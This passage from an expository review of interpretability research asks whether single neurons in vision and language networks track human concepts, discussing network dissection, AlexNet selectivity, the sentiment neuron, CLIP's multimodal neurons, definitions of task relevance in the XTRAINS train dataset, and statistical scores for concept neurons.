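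Bau and colleagues came closer to such a test with a generator, a network that produces pictures instead of classifying them, trained on photographs of churches. They ranked its units by IoU with trees and switched off the 20 best matches. This reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. Forcing 20 door units to high values added doors that suited each building in size and style, but almost never put a door in the sky. The units clearly influence their concepts, but nearly half of the tree area remained without the best tree units, and the effect of the door units depended on the rest of the picture.

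Whether trees are relevant depends on the task. For a network that recognises churches, trees would be present in the data but irrelevant, because a church can exist without them. The generator had to imitate the photographs, so anything commonly visible in them was relevant, including trees.

### How selective the object detectors are

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that these methods make units look more selective than they are. They studied AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes of animals and objects, and recorded how about 5,200 of its units responded to the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly.

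Of the 60 photographs that activated one unit most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. Those 59 were only 5% of the collection's 1,241 monarch photographs, and another 72 produced zero activation. The top 60 photographs are therefore very little evidence of how the unit responds to other photographs of monarchs.

Gale and colleagues also tested a score that compares a unit's average activation for one class with its average for all others. More than 1,400 units in a single layer scored above 0.9 out of 1. Because the score ignores how activations vary around these averages, a unit that is silent for nearly every input can score close to 1 even if it is silent for much of its own class.

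They preferred measures from signal detection, which use every picture. One of these picks the threshold that gives the highest value of

informedness = share of the class above the threshold + share of other pictures below it − 1

Guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 1. The monarch unit scored 0.82, and the highest score in the study was 0.91, for another monarch unit. Gale and colleagues emphasised that more than 99% of the pictures above the best threshold did not show monarchs, and concluded that such units are not object detectors.

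That percentage mostly reflects how rare monarchs are in the collection. If every monarch and only a tenth of the other pictures passed a threshold, the others would outnumber the monarchs by 58 to 1. In a test with equal numbers of both, accuracy is (1 + informedness) / 2, so the two units would classify about 91% and 95% of the pictures correctly. By the same formula, the airplane unit's accuracy of 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. Gale and colleagues thus rejected units that separate their class better than one Bau and colleagues presented as a success.

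The comparison somewhat favours the monarch units, because AlexNet had learned to name monarchs, whereas the airplane unit arose without an airplane label and was tested on a new set of photographs. The two teams disagree more about which units should be called "detectors" than about how the units behave. Gale and colleagues accept that this is a question of terminology. The lesson for the Type A test is that a neuron can do well on the test's equal numbers of positive and negative samples and still raise mostly false alarms where its concept is rare.

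No unit that Gale and colleagues examined met the strictest standard, which requires a unit to respond more to every member of a class than to anything else. The best one responded more to 8% of the monarch butterfly pictures than to any picture from another class. Jeffrey Bowers, a member of the team, and others had earlier found units that met the standard in small networks that learned to recall lists of words. Such units did not appear when the networks learned the words one at a time. Bowers and colleagues argued that a network needs these units to hold several words at once because distributed patterns would blend together. Gale and colleagues note that the difference in network size could also explain why their results differ from the earlier ones.

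Their study is also limited because it scored AlexNet's units against the network's own output classes, so a unit that detected orange wings well would look like a bad butterfly detector. They suggest that the monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other images. They also found that the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three other networks were no more selective than AlexNet's. None of the three reached Zhou's 75% precision, and one had a precision of zero.

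### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with a single layer of 4,096 units to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network carried its activations forward from one character to the next, so the activations at the end of a review summarised the whole text.

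Radford and colleagues trained a simple classifier on those final activations to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and found that one unit had an unusually large influence. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. The reviews in the network's training data had no sentiment labels, but knowing the tone of a review helps to predict its next characters, because someone who has complained for three sentences is more likely to write "disappointed" than "delighted".

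Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network wrote new reviews. Holding it at its positive extreme produced favourable reviews, and holding it at its negative extreme produced unfavourable ones with an occasional positive sentence. This was an early technique similar to injection, though they illustrated the effect with sample texts and did not measure its size.

They inferred from the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training new classifiers without the unit. The table gives each classifier's percentage accuracy on four collections of reviews.

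| Units available to the classifier | Stanford | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in every collection except the Stanford sentences, where accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. The inference from the small gap was therefore wrong, since two sources can each be nearly sufficient if they contain the same information.

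The sentiment neuron is still remarkable, since it took about a hundred ordinary units to match it. Donnelly and Roegiest also found a similar neuron, with the signs reversed, when they trained their own copy of the network. They showed that other units carry sentiment information too, but they removed the neuron only from the input to a separate classifier, so their results don't show what the language model would do without it. Radford's intervention suggests that the model uses this neuron when it generates text.

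Another of their experiments raises doubts about which concept is involved. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford sentence, and the accuracy of the classifier that used all the final activations dropped from 91.76% to 52.17%. For short texts, the final activations seem to follow the tone of the latest words more than the tone of the whole text. The two usually match in ordinary reviews, so someone testing only on those would label both concepts "sentiment".

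### Neurons for people in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that some units in the part of CLIP that processes pictures resemble the Halle Berry neuron. One responds to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, to drawings of the character and to pictures of the word "spider". The response to the written word is equivalent to the name test that few human neurons passed. The unit also responds to actual spiders, so its concept is broader than one character.

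The most detailed case is a unit for Donald Trump. Goh and colleagues collected about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Over 90% of the pictures that activated it most strongly were related to Trump. Pictures of close associates such as Mike Pence activated it less strongly. Like the precision score, the 90% figure covers only the strongest activations, so it doesn't measure how many pictures of Trump activate the unit modestly.

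To find out how common such units are, they examined a sample of 50. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic with recognisable parts, and could not make sense of the remaining 6%. But most of the people CLIP recognises have no unit of their own, and the network represents them with combinations of units. The Trump unit, for example, helps represent Pence. Places can work the same way. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the research, reports that CLIP often recognises photographs of San Francisco, although the researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and found none.

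It is hard to tell from CLIP whether units track concepts relevant to the task or concepts merely present in the images. People write captions about almost anything, so nearly every visible concept is relevant to CLIP to some degree. Even its units for watermarks might help with the task, if captions of stock photographs have a recognisable style. Trump is relevant because naming him in a caption requires recognising him, but he was also very common in the pictures, which dated from around 2019. Goh and colleagues suspect that who gets a unit depends partly on how common the person is in the pictures and how strongly people react to them.

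Some evidence suggests that CLIP relies on these units. One of them responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", and writing those characters across a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. However, the writing changes the input to the whole network, so this test does not isolate the unit's contribution. Goh and colleagues were wary of calling the units they found "concept neurons" because they thought the term might lead people to read too much into them. They preferred to compare the units to topics, since each responds strongly to a central case and more weakly to things associated with it.

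### Freiesleben's three assumptions

Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, assessed much of this evidence in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. He divides the popular view of networks and concepts into three assumptions and finds weaker evidence for each than for the one before it.

Freiesleben considers it established that networks work well in practice, given their success on so many kinds of data, although theory does not guarantee that training will find a good predictor. He notes exceptions where a network relies on a shortcut, such as telling huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

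There is evidence both for and against the claim that networks learn human concepts in order to classify images. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a network for a new task, which would fail if the network had learned only quirks of its first dataset. Tests with labelled examples also show that classifiers rely on some human concepts, such as the colour red for fire engines. But noise that people can't see can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, so networks must also use features that people don't.

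Freiesleben sets two conditions for a single unit to represent a concept. The unit must be active when the concept is present, which he calls coactivation. It must also play the concept's functional role, so that removing or manipulating the unit removes or changes the concept's contribution to the network's answer. He argues that the units in the literature often meet the first condition only weakly and have not been shown to meet the second.

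On coactivation, he objects that even the best examples in *Network Dissection* had an IoU of about 0.3, and that the threshold of 0.04 was given without justification. In the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units passed that threshold for any concept, and up to 37 units matched "airplane". These are fair objections to calling the units "detectors". But IoU measures how well a unit outlines an object, while the Type A test requires only that the unit indicate the object is present. A unit can do that without outlining the object, as the airplane unit's 85.6% accuracy shows.

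Freiesleben cites ablations in which removing a unit reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. The results for VGG-16 give some reason to doubt this prediction, since removing 20 units there brought accuracy on the average scene close to chance. He also cites Donnelly and Roegiest as evidence that removing a meaningful neuron has little effect, but their ablation did not change the running language model.

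His last argument is that networks don't need selective units. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos added a term to the loss that reduces units' selectivity for particular classes, and found that this can improve accuracy. A network can therefore do without such units, but ordinary training may still produce them, and a network that has them may still use them.

Freiesleben ends with a challenge. He would be convinced by a network whose units coactivate with human concepts and whose answers lose those concepts when the units are removed. The injection experiments on the Type A network bear on the third assumption, mainly its condition about functional role.

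### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

More recently, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brought the competing measures into one framework and proposed sanity checks that a good measure should pass. It defines a unit broadly, as anything that turns an input into a single number. Besides neurons, this includes directions in activation space and the outputs of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that split a layer's activations into more interpretable parts. A concept can therefore have its own unit without having its own neuron.

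*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) measures selectivity in vision models with an AI judge in place of Zhou's online workers. The judge, GPT-5.4, decides whether a single visual feature explains all the pictures that most activate a unit. The study compares "Rosetta" neurons, which have counterparts in separately trained models, with randomly chosen neurons from the same model, in five trials of 100 neurons each. Unlike in Gale's study, a unit that responds to striped patterns on unrelated objects counts as selective. But because the judge sees only the top pictures, the method can't measure how many other striped pictures fail to activate the unit, which is the same weakness Gale and colleagues found in precision scores.

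Research on animals has moved towards single neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) generated verbal descriptions of what neurons in the monkey visual system respond to, and concluded that words can capture the selectivity of most of them. It draws a parallel with the dispute over artificial networks between researchers who stress superposition and those who find single units interpretable. Its results favour the second view for brains, particularly when researchers test a wide range of pictures, but it says they do not settle the debate.

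For vision networks, the disagreement is now narrower than it was in 2014. The rotation experiment is good evidence that training aligns some concepts with single units, and Gale and colleagues agree that some units respond more to one class than to others. But none of these studies found a hidden unit in a large image classifier that perfectly separates one class from the rest, and CLIP recognises things it has no dedicated unit for. It is still unclear how much a network's use of a concept depends on the units that track it best, because few experiments have chosen units by concept and then measured how changing them affects the network's use of that concept.

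The link between single-neuron concepts and task relevance is even less certain. Zhou's correlations support it, but the other studies mostly looked for concepts that single units represented and explained afterwards why the network might need them. When the task is as broad as captioning images from across the internet, researchers can almost always find such an explanation. In a proper test, they would have to decide which concepts are relevant before looking at the neurons.

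## Deciding which concepts are relevant to the task

In 2023, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested the Type A network with four relevant concepts (empty train, war train, passenger car and reinforced car) and four non-relevant ones (long wagon, open-roof car, long freight train and mixed train). They used the same eight in 2025. The hypothesis predicts concept neurons only for the relevant concepts, so misclassifying a concept could make the hypothesis seem better or worse supported than it is.

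### The formal definition

The rule for sorting the concepts comes from the 2021 paper, in which de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite studied probes. In words, a concept C₁ is relevant to a class C₂ if some consistent set of facts does not imply that a thing belongs to C₂, but does imply it once we add that the thing belongs to C₁. In symbols, there must be a set of facts A such that:

- (T, A) ⊭ C₂(x)
- (T, A ∪ {C₁(x)}) ⊨ C₂(x)
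- (T, A ∪ {C₁(x)}) ⊭ ⊥

Here x is the thing in question, for example a train. T is the ontology's general rules, such as "any train with a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train". A holds facts about particular things, such as "x has wagon w" or "w is not long". The sign ⊨ means "logically implies", ⊭ means "does not imply", and ⊥ is a contradiction. The last condition is necessary because contradictory facts imply everything, so without this condition any concept that contradicted A would count as relevant. Each fact in A must also be a simple statement or the negation of one. Otherwise A could include "if x has an open-roof car, x is Type A", and open-roof cars would be relevant by assumption.

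To check reinforced cars, let A contain the facts that x has a wagon w and that w is a passenger car. These do not imply that x is Type A, because all its walls may be ordinary. If we add that x has a reinforced car, x must be a war train and therefore Type A. These facts are consistent, so reinforced cars are relevant. Passenger cars are relevant by the same argument with the two car types swapped. "War train" and "empty train" are also relevant, because each implies Type A on its own. If we instead add an open-roof car to the train with a passenger car, nothing new follows, because the rules for war trains and empty trains do not involve roofs.

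However, the definition requires only one set of facts that works, and a contrived set makes even open-roof cars relevant. Suppose a train has two loaded wagons, neither with an open roof. One of them has reinforced walls, and the train is not a long freight train. Both wagons could carry freight, so these facts do not make it Type A. Now add that the train has an open-roof car:

1. The open-roof car must be a third wagon, and the ontology counts any train with three wagons as long.
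2. A long train with two freight wagons would be a long freight train, which this one is not, so it has at most one freight wagon.
3. At least one of the two loaded wagons therefore carries passengers. Since the train also has a reinforced car, it is Type A.

The same argument works for long wagons. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite list both concepts as non-relevant, which is sensible, since nobody would identify a war train this way. But their formal definition gives that result only if we restrict A further. Allowing only facts about individual wagons would block this argument, because "not a long freight train" describes the whole train.

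### Mixed trains and the one-way rule

The ontology's rule for mixed trains is:

∃has.FreightWagon ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar ⊓ ∃has.EmptyWagon ⊑ MixedTrain

Like the rule for war trains, this rule works in only one direction. Any train with all three kinds of wagon is mixed, but the ontology doesn't state that a mixed train must have all three. We therefore can't conclude that a mixed train has a passenger car, so even if we know it also has a reinforced car, we can't conclude that it is Type A. This makes "mixed train" non-relevant under the definition.

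In the pictures, however, a train has the label "mixed train" only if all three kinds of wagon are present, because De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues computed the class labels by reasoning with these rules. Every train with that label therefore has a passenger car and needs only a reinforced car to be Type A. If the rule worked in both directions, as the rule for empty trains does, "mixed train" would be relevant for the same reason as "passenger car".

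"Mixed train" is a poor example of a non-relevant concept because mixed trains are more likely to be Type A than trains in general. The generator gives each wagon a 20% chance of reinforced walls, so about 49% of mixed trains with three wagons and 59% of those with four are Type A, while its published probabilities imply that fewer than a fifth of all trains are Type A. The network's training set was half Type A, which strengthens the association. If both halves were random samples, more than 80% of the mixed trains in the training set were Type A. This may be why "mixed train" later scored highest of the four.

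### Freight wagons and evidence against a class

The formal definition also covers only evidence for a class. A freight wagon is evidence against Type A because it rules out an empty train, but it can never establish that a train is Type A. Suppose we already know that a train has a reinforced car. If it is not Type A, it has no passenger car and is not empty, so it must have a freight wagon. Finding a freight wagon therefore eliminates none of the ways the train could fail to be Type A. If we don't know whether the train has a reinforced car, finding a freight wagon doesn't show whether it has one.

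By the formal definition, freight wagons are not relevant to Type A, yet de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite treated them as relevant in 2021. This fits their informal definition, which requires only that knowledge about one concept can let us infer knowledge about the other. Knowing that a train has no freight wagon can let us infer its type. If it also has a reinforced car, then either it has a passenger car or all its wagons are empty, and it is Type A in both cases. To match the informal definition, a formal one would have to count a concept as relevant if its presence or absence can establish that something is in the class or that it is not.

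Which concepts we count as relevant affects how we interpret the evidence. In 2021, probes for war trains, empty trains and reinforced cars were about 99% accurate using two to four of the Type A network's activations. The probe for freight wagons used 453 and was 93% accurate. If freight wagons are relevant to the task, they appear to be a relevant concept without a good neuron of its own; otherwise, the result fits the hypothesis. The 2023 and 2025 tests left out freight wagons.

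### Association with the label

Other researchers have defined relevance statistically, mostly to decide which variables to give a model. In the simplest definition, a concept is relevant if knowing whether it is present changes the probability of the class. Mixed trains are clearly relevant by this standard. Long wagons and open-roof cars are also slightly relevant, because a train with more wagons is more likely to have any given kind of wagon, including the two that make a war train.

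Whether a concept is associated with a class depends on the choice of pictures as well as on the task. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also trained a network to recognise another class, Type C, and found that they could use a probe to read "long train" from it, even though they class that concept as non-relevant to Type C. They attribute this to a bias in the dataset, because most Type C pictures show long trains.

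A task can also require a concept that has no association with the label. A train with a passenger car is more likely to be a war train but cannot be an empty one. If the generator drew enough empty trains, these two effects would cancel out, and passenger cars would be equally common in Type A trains and in others. A network would still have to detect passenger cars to classify trains with reinforced cars correctly.

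### Usefulness to an ideal solver

Another approach defines relevance by what would help an ideal solver, which always makes the best possible guess from the information it has. *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011) describes two grades of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone always makes the ideal solver less accurate. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but improves the solver's accuracy when added to some subset of the other features. *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* notes that weak relevance allows for features that are relevant but redundant.

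Strong relevance is too strict a test for the XTRAINS labels. Suppose the solver has every label except Type A. If we remove "passenger car", it can still use "war train" and "empty train". If we remove "war train", it can work out the answer from "passenger car" and "reinforced car". No label is indispensable, so none is strongly relevant. The 2011 paper gives a similar example from a dataset called Madelon, where fifteen of the twenty relevant attributes are combinations of the other five, and none of the twenty is strongly relevant.

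Weak relevance is too lenient. On a balanced set of pictures, a solver that knew only whether a train was mixed would do better than chance, and one that knew only about open roofs would do very slightly better than chance. Both concepts are therefore weakly relevant. The two grades are also not directly usable in practice, as *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) points out, because they require evaluating every subset of the features. For a single XTRAINS concept, there are about 137 billion subsets of the other yes-or-no labels.

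De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a third network to recognise a class called Type B, for which long wagons are relevant. Their probes had more difficulty reading "long wagon" from that network, and they suggest that the concept was redundant because the network had already learned "long train" and "passenger train". A network may therefore lack a neuron for a relevant concept because it uses an equivalent concept instead.

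### Use by the network itself

A concept could also count as relevant if this network uses it. This corresponds to the functional role that Freiesleben requires in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. In his example, Newton's law of gravity, the variable m represents mass because increasing it increases the predicted gravitational pull. Similarly, a network uses "reinforced car" if changing its representation of reinforced cars changes its answer.

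The relationships between concepts that a network uses can differ from those the ontology implies. The ontology implies that a train with a passenger car can't be empty. But when de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite injected "passenger car" while the Type A network processed 1,000 pictures of empty trains, a probe for "empty train" switched to "absent" for only 2% of them. When they injected "empty train" while the network processed pictures of trains with passenger cars, the probe for "passenger car" switched to "absent" for 95.6% of them.

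The table compares the two lists with the formal definition and with the association that the generator's probabilities imply.

| Concept | Classification by de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite | Formal definition, taken literally | Association with Type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced car | relevant | relevant | strong |
| Freight wagon | relevant | non-relevant | negative |
| Mixed train | non-relevant | non-relevant | strong |
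| Long wagon, open-roof car | non-relevant | relevant, through contrived facts | weak |

The lists of relevant and non-relevant concepts have to come from the task, so that the experiment can test whether the network uses the relevant ones. If "relevant" meant "used by the network", a concept whose neurons had no effect would move to the non-relevant list, and a neuron for open roofs that influenced the answer would make open roofs relevant. No result could then count against the hypothesis that the network has neurons for relevant concepts and uses them.

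### Choosing concepts without an ontology

Few tasks come with an ontology, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite list having to identify suitable concepts as one of their method's two main limitations. In their tests on real photographs, they used two substitutes for an ontology.

For road signs, they took the relevant concepts from the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, a treaty that describes signs by features including black symbols and black bands. Their network sorted photographs of German signs into four types: road closed, other prohibitory signs, the end of all restrictions, and the end of a specific restriction. Adding a black symbol to a road-closed sign should make it one of the other prohibitory signs, and adding a black band should make it an end-of-all-restrictions sign. Injecting these concepts usually changed the network's answer as expected. The treaty, like the ontology,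 is independent of the network, so using it avoids the circularity.

No such document defines the Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog breed that the experimenters picked at random from the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They guessed that the dog's face mattered and covered it in every test photograph of the breed, which reduced the network's accuracy from 70% to 36%. This measures how much the network uses the face by changing the pictures without changing the neurons. It doesn't assume that any neuron tracks faces, so it is a fair starting point for asking whether single neurons do. It can't test whether networks are more likely to track concepts that their task requires than other concepts, because the experimenters chose a concept that the network already depended on.

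Covering the face also puts an unnatural patch in the picture, which could lower accuracy by itself. Covering an equally large part of the dog's body would show how much of the drop is due to the face. Neither experiment on photographs included non-relevant concepts, so only the trains provide the comparison needed to test the hypothesis.

A more systematic option is to learn the rules from the network. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, by Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, describes a method in which people label some pictures for a set of candidate concepts, probes detect those concepts in the network's activations, and a program searches for a short rule that reproduces the network's answers. Fulde reports that the rule for each type of train used an average of three of the eleven candidate concepts.

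The resulting list depends on the candidates. When they described whole trains, the program found that Type A means a war train or an empty train. When they described wagons, it found a different rule:

TypeA ≡ (∃has.PassengerCar ⊔ ¬∃has.FreightWagon) ⊓ (∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊔ ¬∃has.PassengerCar)

A Type A train has a passenger car or no freight wagon, and it has a reinforced car or no passenger car. This rule picks out the same trains as the verbal definition of Type A, but it adds freight wagons. A concept that the program leaves out may be redundant, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite warn that such rules mostly capture correlations with the network's output. The method also reintroduces some of the circularity, because it considers only concepts that probes can already read from the network.

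### Predicting the next word

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. The formal definition of relevance cannot be applied to this task, because no ontology implies what the next token will be. If relevance is defined by association instead, almost every concept is relevant. For example, the concept of an open-roof car helps to predict the end of "It rained all night and the wagon had no roof, so the grain was ...".

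A near-perfect neuron for open-roof cars would count against the hypothesis in the Type A network, but not in a language model, because there the concept sometimes helps with the task. We therefore lose the half of the test that checks whether irrelevant concepts lack such neurons. Asking what an ideal solver would need doesn't separate relevant concepts from irrelevant ones either. If the text so far already shows whether a concept is present, an ideal solver with the whole text gains nothing from a separate label for it.

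Relevance has to be a matter of degree. One measure is how much a concept lowers the model's average loss, which for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. If a concept matters for one word in 10,000 and doubles the probability of the correct word each time, it lowers the average loss by (ln 2)/10,000, or about 0.00007. A concept that does the same for one word in 100 lowers it by about 0.007. If neurons are scarce, the hypothesis would predict that neurons track concepts more clearly when those concepts lower the loss more. Testing this would require comparing concepts that are equally common in the text but differ in usefulness, because frequency alone might also cause neurons to form for a concept.

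Researchers could instead invent concepts that almost never help with the task, such as whether the number of letters so far is divisible by seven. But such a property may be much harder for a network to compute than the topic or tone of a text, and the network might lack a neuron for it only for that reason. The trains largely avoid this problem, because an open roof is about as easy to detect as a circle in a wagon.

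Researchers can also narrow the task with a prompt, for example by describing a train and asking whether it is Type A. The ontology then applies again, and "open roof" is non-relevant. However, the model formed its neurons while learning to predict text of every kind, so it may have one for open roofs whatever the prompt. Patients' concept cells raise the same difficulty, since most of them existed before the experiment. With a narrow prompt, researchers can therefore use the hypothesis to predict which neurons the model will use to answer, but not which neurons it will have.

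## Scoring each neuron against a concept

To find out whether the Type A network has a neuron for passenger cars, an experimenter has to score about two million neurons and decide which scores are high enough. With the usual 200 positive and 200 negative samples, this requires comparing about 800 million activations per concept. In 2025, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite held out a fifth of the samples to set a threshold on the sensitivity score, and counted every neuron above it as a concept neuron. They tried three formulas for the score, and a given value means something different in each.

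### Three measures of separation

Suppose a neuron has these activations for ten pictures:

| | Activations |
|---|---|
| Passenger car present | 0.9, 1.4, 2.0, 2.3, 3.1 |
| Passenger car absent | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 |

The neuron separates the two groups well, except that one picture without a passenger car activates it more strongly (1.1) than one picture with a passenger car (0.9).

The first score is Spearman's rank correlation between the activation and the label. We number the activations from lowest to highest and check whether the positive samples get the high numbers. If half of the N pictures are positive and no two activations are equal, the standard calculation simplifies to

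rank correlation = √3 · |R₊ − R₋| / √(N² − 1)

Here R₊ is the average rank of the positive samples and R₋ is the average rank of the negative samples. In the example these are 7.8 and 3.2, so the score is 0.80. Because the score is an absolute value, a neuron with low activations for passenger cars scores as well as one with high activations.

Both versions of the paper print a different formula, |1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))|, where n is the number of positive samples and each d is the activation for one positive sample minus the activation for one negative sample. The standard formula has the same form, but n is the number of all samples and each d is the difference between one sample's two ranks. The printed formula would give a perfect score of 1 to a neuron that always outputs zero. With 200 pairs, it would also give more than 0.999 to any neuron whose paired activations differ by about 1. The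 reported scores are very different from these, so they almost certainly come from the standard calculation.

The second score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the label from this one neuron:

accuracy = (positives classified as present + negatives classified as absent) / (all samples)

A linear classifier with a single number as input consists of a cut-off and a choice of which side means "present". A cut-off of 1.2 classifies nine of the ten pictures correctly, so the accuracy is 0.90.

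The third score compares two curves, f₊ and f₋, which show how densely the activations of the positive and negative samples are packed around each value x:

overlap score = 1 − ∫ min(f₊(x), f₋(x)) dx

The integral is the area that lies under both curves, which is 0 if the curves don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite estimate each curve by placing a small bump at every recorded activation and adding up the bumps, a method called kernel density estimation. For ten pictures, a bar chart is enough. If we divide the activations at 0.85 and 1.2, the middle bar contains a fifth of each group and the groups share no other bar, so the overlap is 0.2 and the score is 0.80.

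### How the scores are related

The accuracy and the overlap score are two versions of the same measure. For each activation, the best possible classifier chooses whichever group is more common at that value. On a balanced set it is wrong for half of the overlapping area, so

overlap score = 2 × accuracy − 1

In 2023, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite made two separate counts of concept neurons, one of neurons with accuracy above 0.95 and one of neurons with an overlap score above 0.90. By this formula, the two thresholds are equivalent. The overlap score also equals the informedness that Gale and colleagues used for AlexNet, as long as one cut-off is enough to separate the groups.

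The 2023 threshold for rank correlation was lower, at 0.85, but no more lenient, because the maximum score here is about 0.87 rather than the usual 1. The label has only two values, while the ranks run from 1 to N. Even if every positive sample ranks above every negative one, the average ranks differ by only N/2, and the formula gives √3/2.

The rank correlation can also be converted into the area under the ROC curve, the measure that Quian Quiroga and colleagues used for the Jennifer Aniston neuron. This area, A, is the probability that a random positive sample has a higher activation than a random negative one. For large samples, the rank correlation is √3 · |A − ½|, so a score of 0.85 means that A is about 0.99. If the activations for positive and negative samples followed bell curves of equal width, a neuron with this score would have an accuracy of 0.95 and an overlap score of 0.90,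 so all three thresholds would select the same neurons.

In practice the three measures didn't quite agree. For empty trains, 13 neurons passed the threshold for rank correlation, 20 for accuracy and 16 for overlap. For all four relevant concepts, more neurons passed for accuracy than for overlap, probably in part because the bumps widen both curves and make them overlap more. Ties also affect rank correlation, because a ReLU neuron's activation can be exactly zero for many pictures. If the activation were zero for every negative sample and a different positive value for every positive one, the rank correlation would be about 0.93, above the usual maximum.

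The scores differ most when a concept corresponds to a middle range of activations. Suppose a neuron's activation rises with the number of wagons, and the concept is "has exactly two wagons". If the negative samples are trains with one, three or four wagons in equal numbers, the overlap score is a perfect 1, because no other train has the same activation as a train with two wagons. But the best single cut-off is only 83% accurate, and the rank correlation is 0.29. A high overlap score means the activation contains information about the concept, but a later neuron might need more than a single cut-off to use it.

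De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite settled on the overlap score because it worked best for injection while selecting the fewest neurons.

### False alarms when a concept is rare

All three scores give positive and negative samples equal weight. This works for testing whether a neuron separates the two groups, but when the concept is rare, even a neuron that separates them well can fire mostly on samples without the concept, as AlexNet's monarch unit did.

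Suppose a neuron correctly classifies 95% of the inputs that contain its concept and 95% of those that don't, and the concept is present in 1% of inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 contain the concept and the neuron detects 95 of them. Of the other 9,900, it wrongly signals the concept in 495. Only 95 of its 590 detections, or 16%, are correct.

The score also doesn't show whether a neuron's errors are missed concepts or false alarms. The three neurons below have the same accuracy on a balanced set:

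| Detections when present | False alarms when absent | Detections that are correct, concept in 50% of inputs | Detections that are correct, concept in 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% | 91% | 9% |

For a rare concept, the share of a neuron's detections that are correct depends mostly on its false alarm rate. If the concept is present in 1% of inputs and the neuron detects 95% of those cases, the false alarm rate must be below about 1% for at least half of its detections to be correct. With 200 negative images, a 1% rate is only two false alarms, too few to distinguish it reliably from 0.5% or 2%.

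### Finding a concept for each neuron

A group led by Pascal Hitzler at Kansas State University has measured how often neurons respond to things other than their supposed concept. The group starts with a neuron and searches for a concept that describes it, the reverse of de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's approach. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* for the 64 neurons in the dense layer of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and highways.

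For each neuron, they recorded the activations for 1,370 photographs in which people had already labelled the objects. Photographs that produced at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation became positive examples, and those that produced at most 20% became negative examples. A program then looked for a logical description that fitted the positive examples and not the negative ones, a technique called concept induction. Its vocabulary was a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. If no description fitted perfectly, the program ranked the candidates by

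coverage = (positive examples that fit + negative examples that don't fit) / (all examples)

Coverage uses the accuracy formula with the roles reversed, so the concept predicts the neuron's activation. But the positive set is much smaller than the negative one, so a description can have high coverage just by excluding nearly everything. One neuron's best description, "paper towels and jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new photographs of paper towels and jars that the team collected activated the neuron.

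Each label therefore has to be tested on new photographs. Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each labelled concept and used 80% of the results to check the neuron. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron, regardless of how often it responded to images found with other labels. Twenty neurons met this criterion. The neuron labelled "crosswalk", for example, responded to 165 of 186 crosswalk images (89%) and to 29% of the images found with other labels.

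They then tested whether activations in the remaining images were higher for target images than for the others. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which depends on the same probability A as the rank correlation. Nineteen of the twenty neurons passed. However, passing only shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and with enough images even a small difference is significant. The neuron labelled "slope", for example, passed with an average activation of 1.59 for slopes and 1.37 for everything else.

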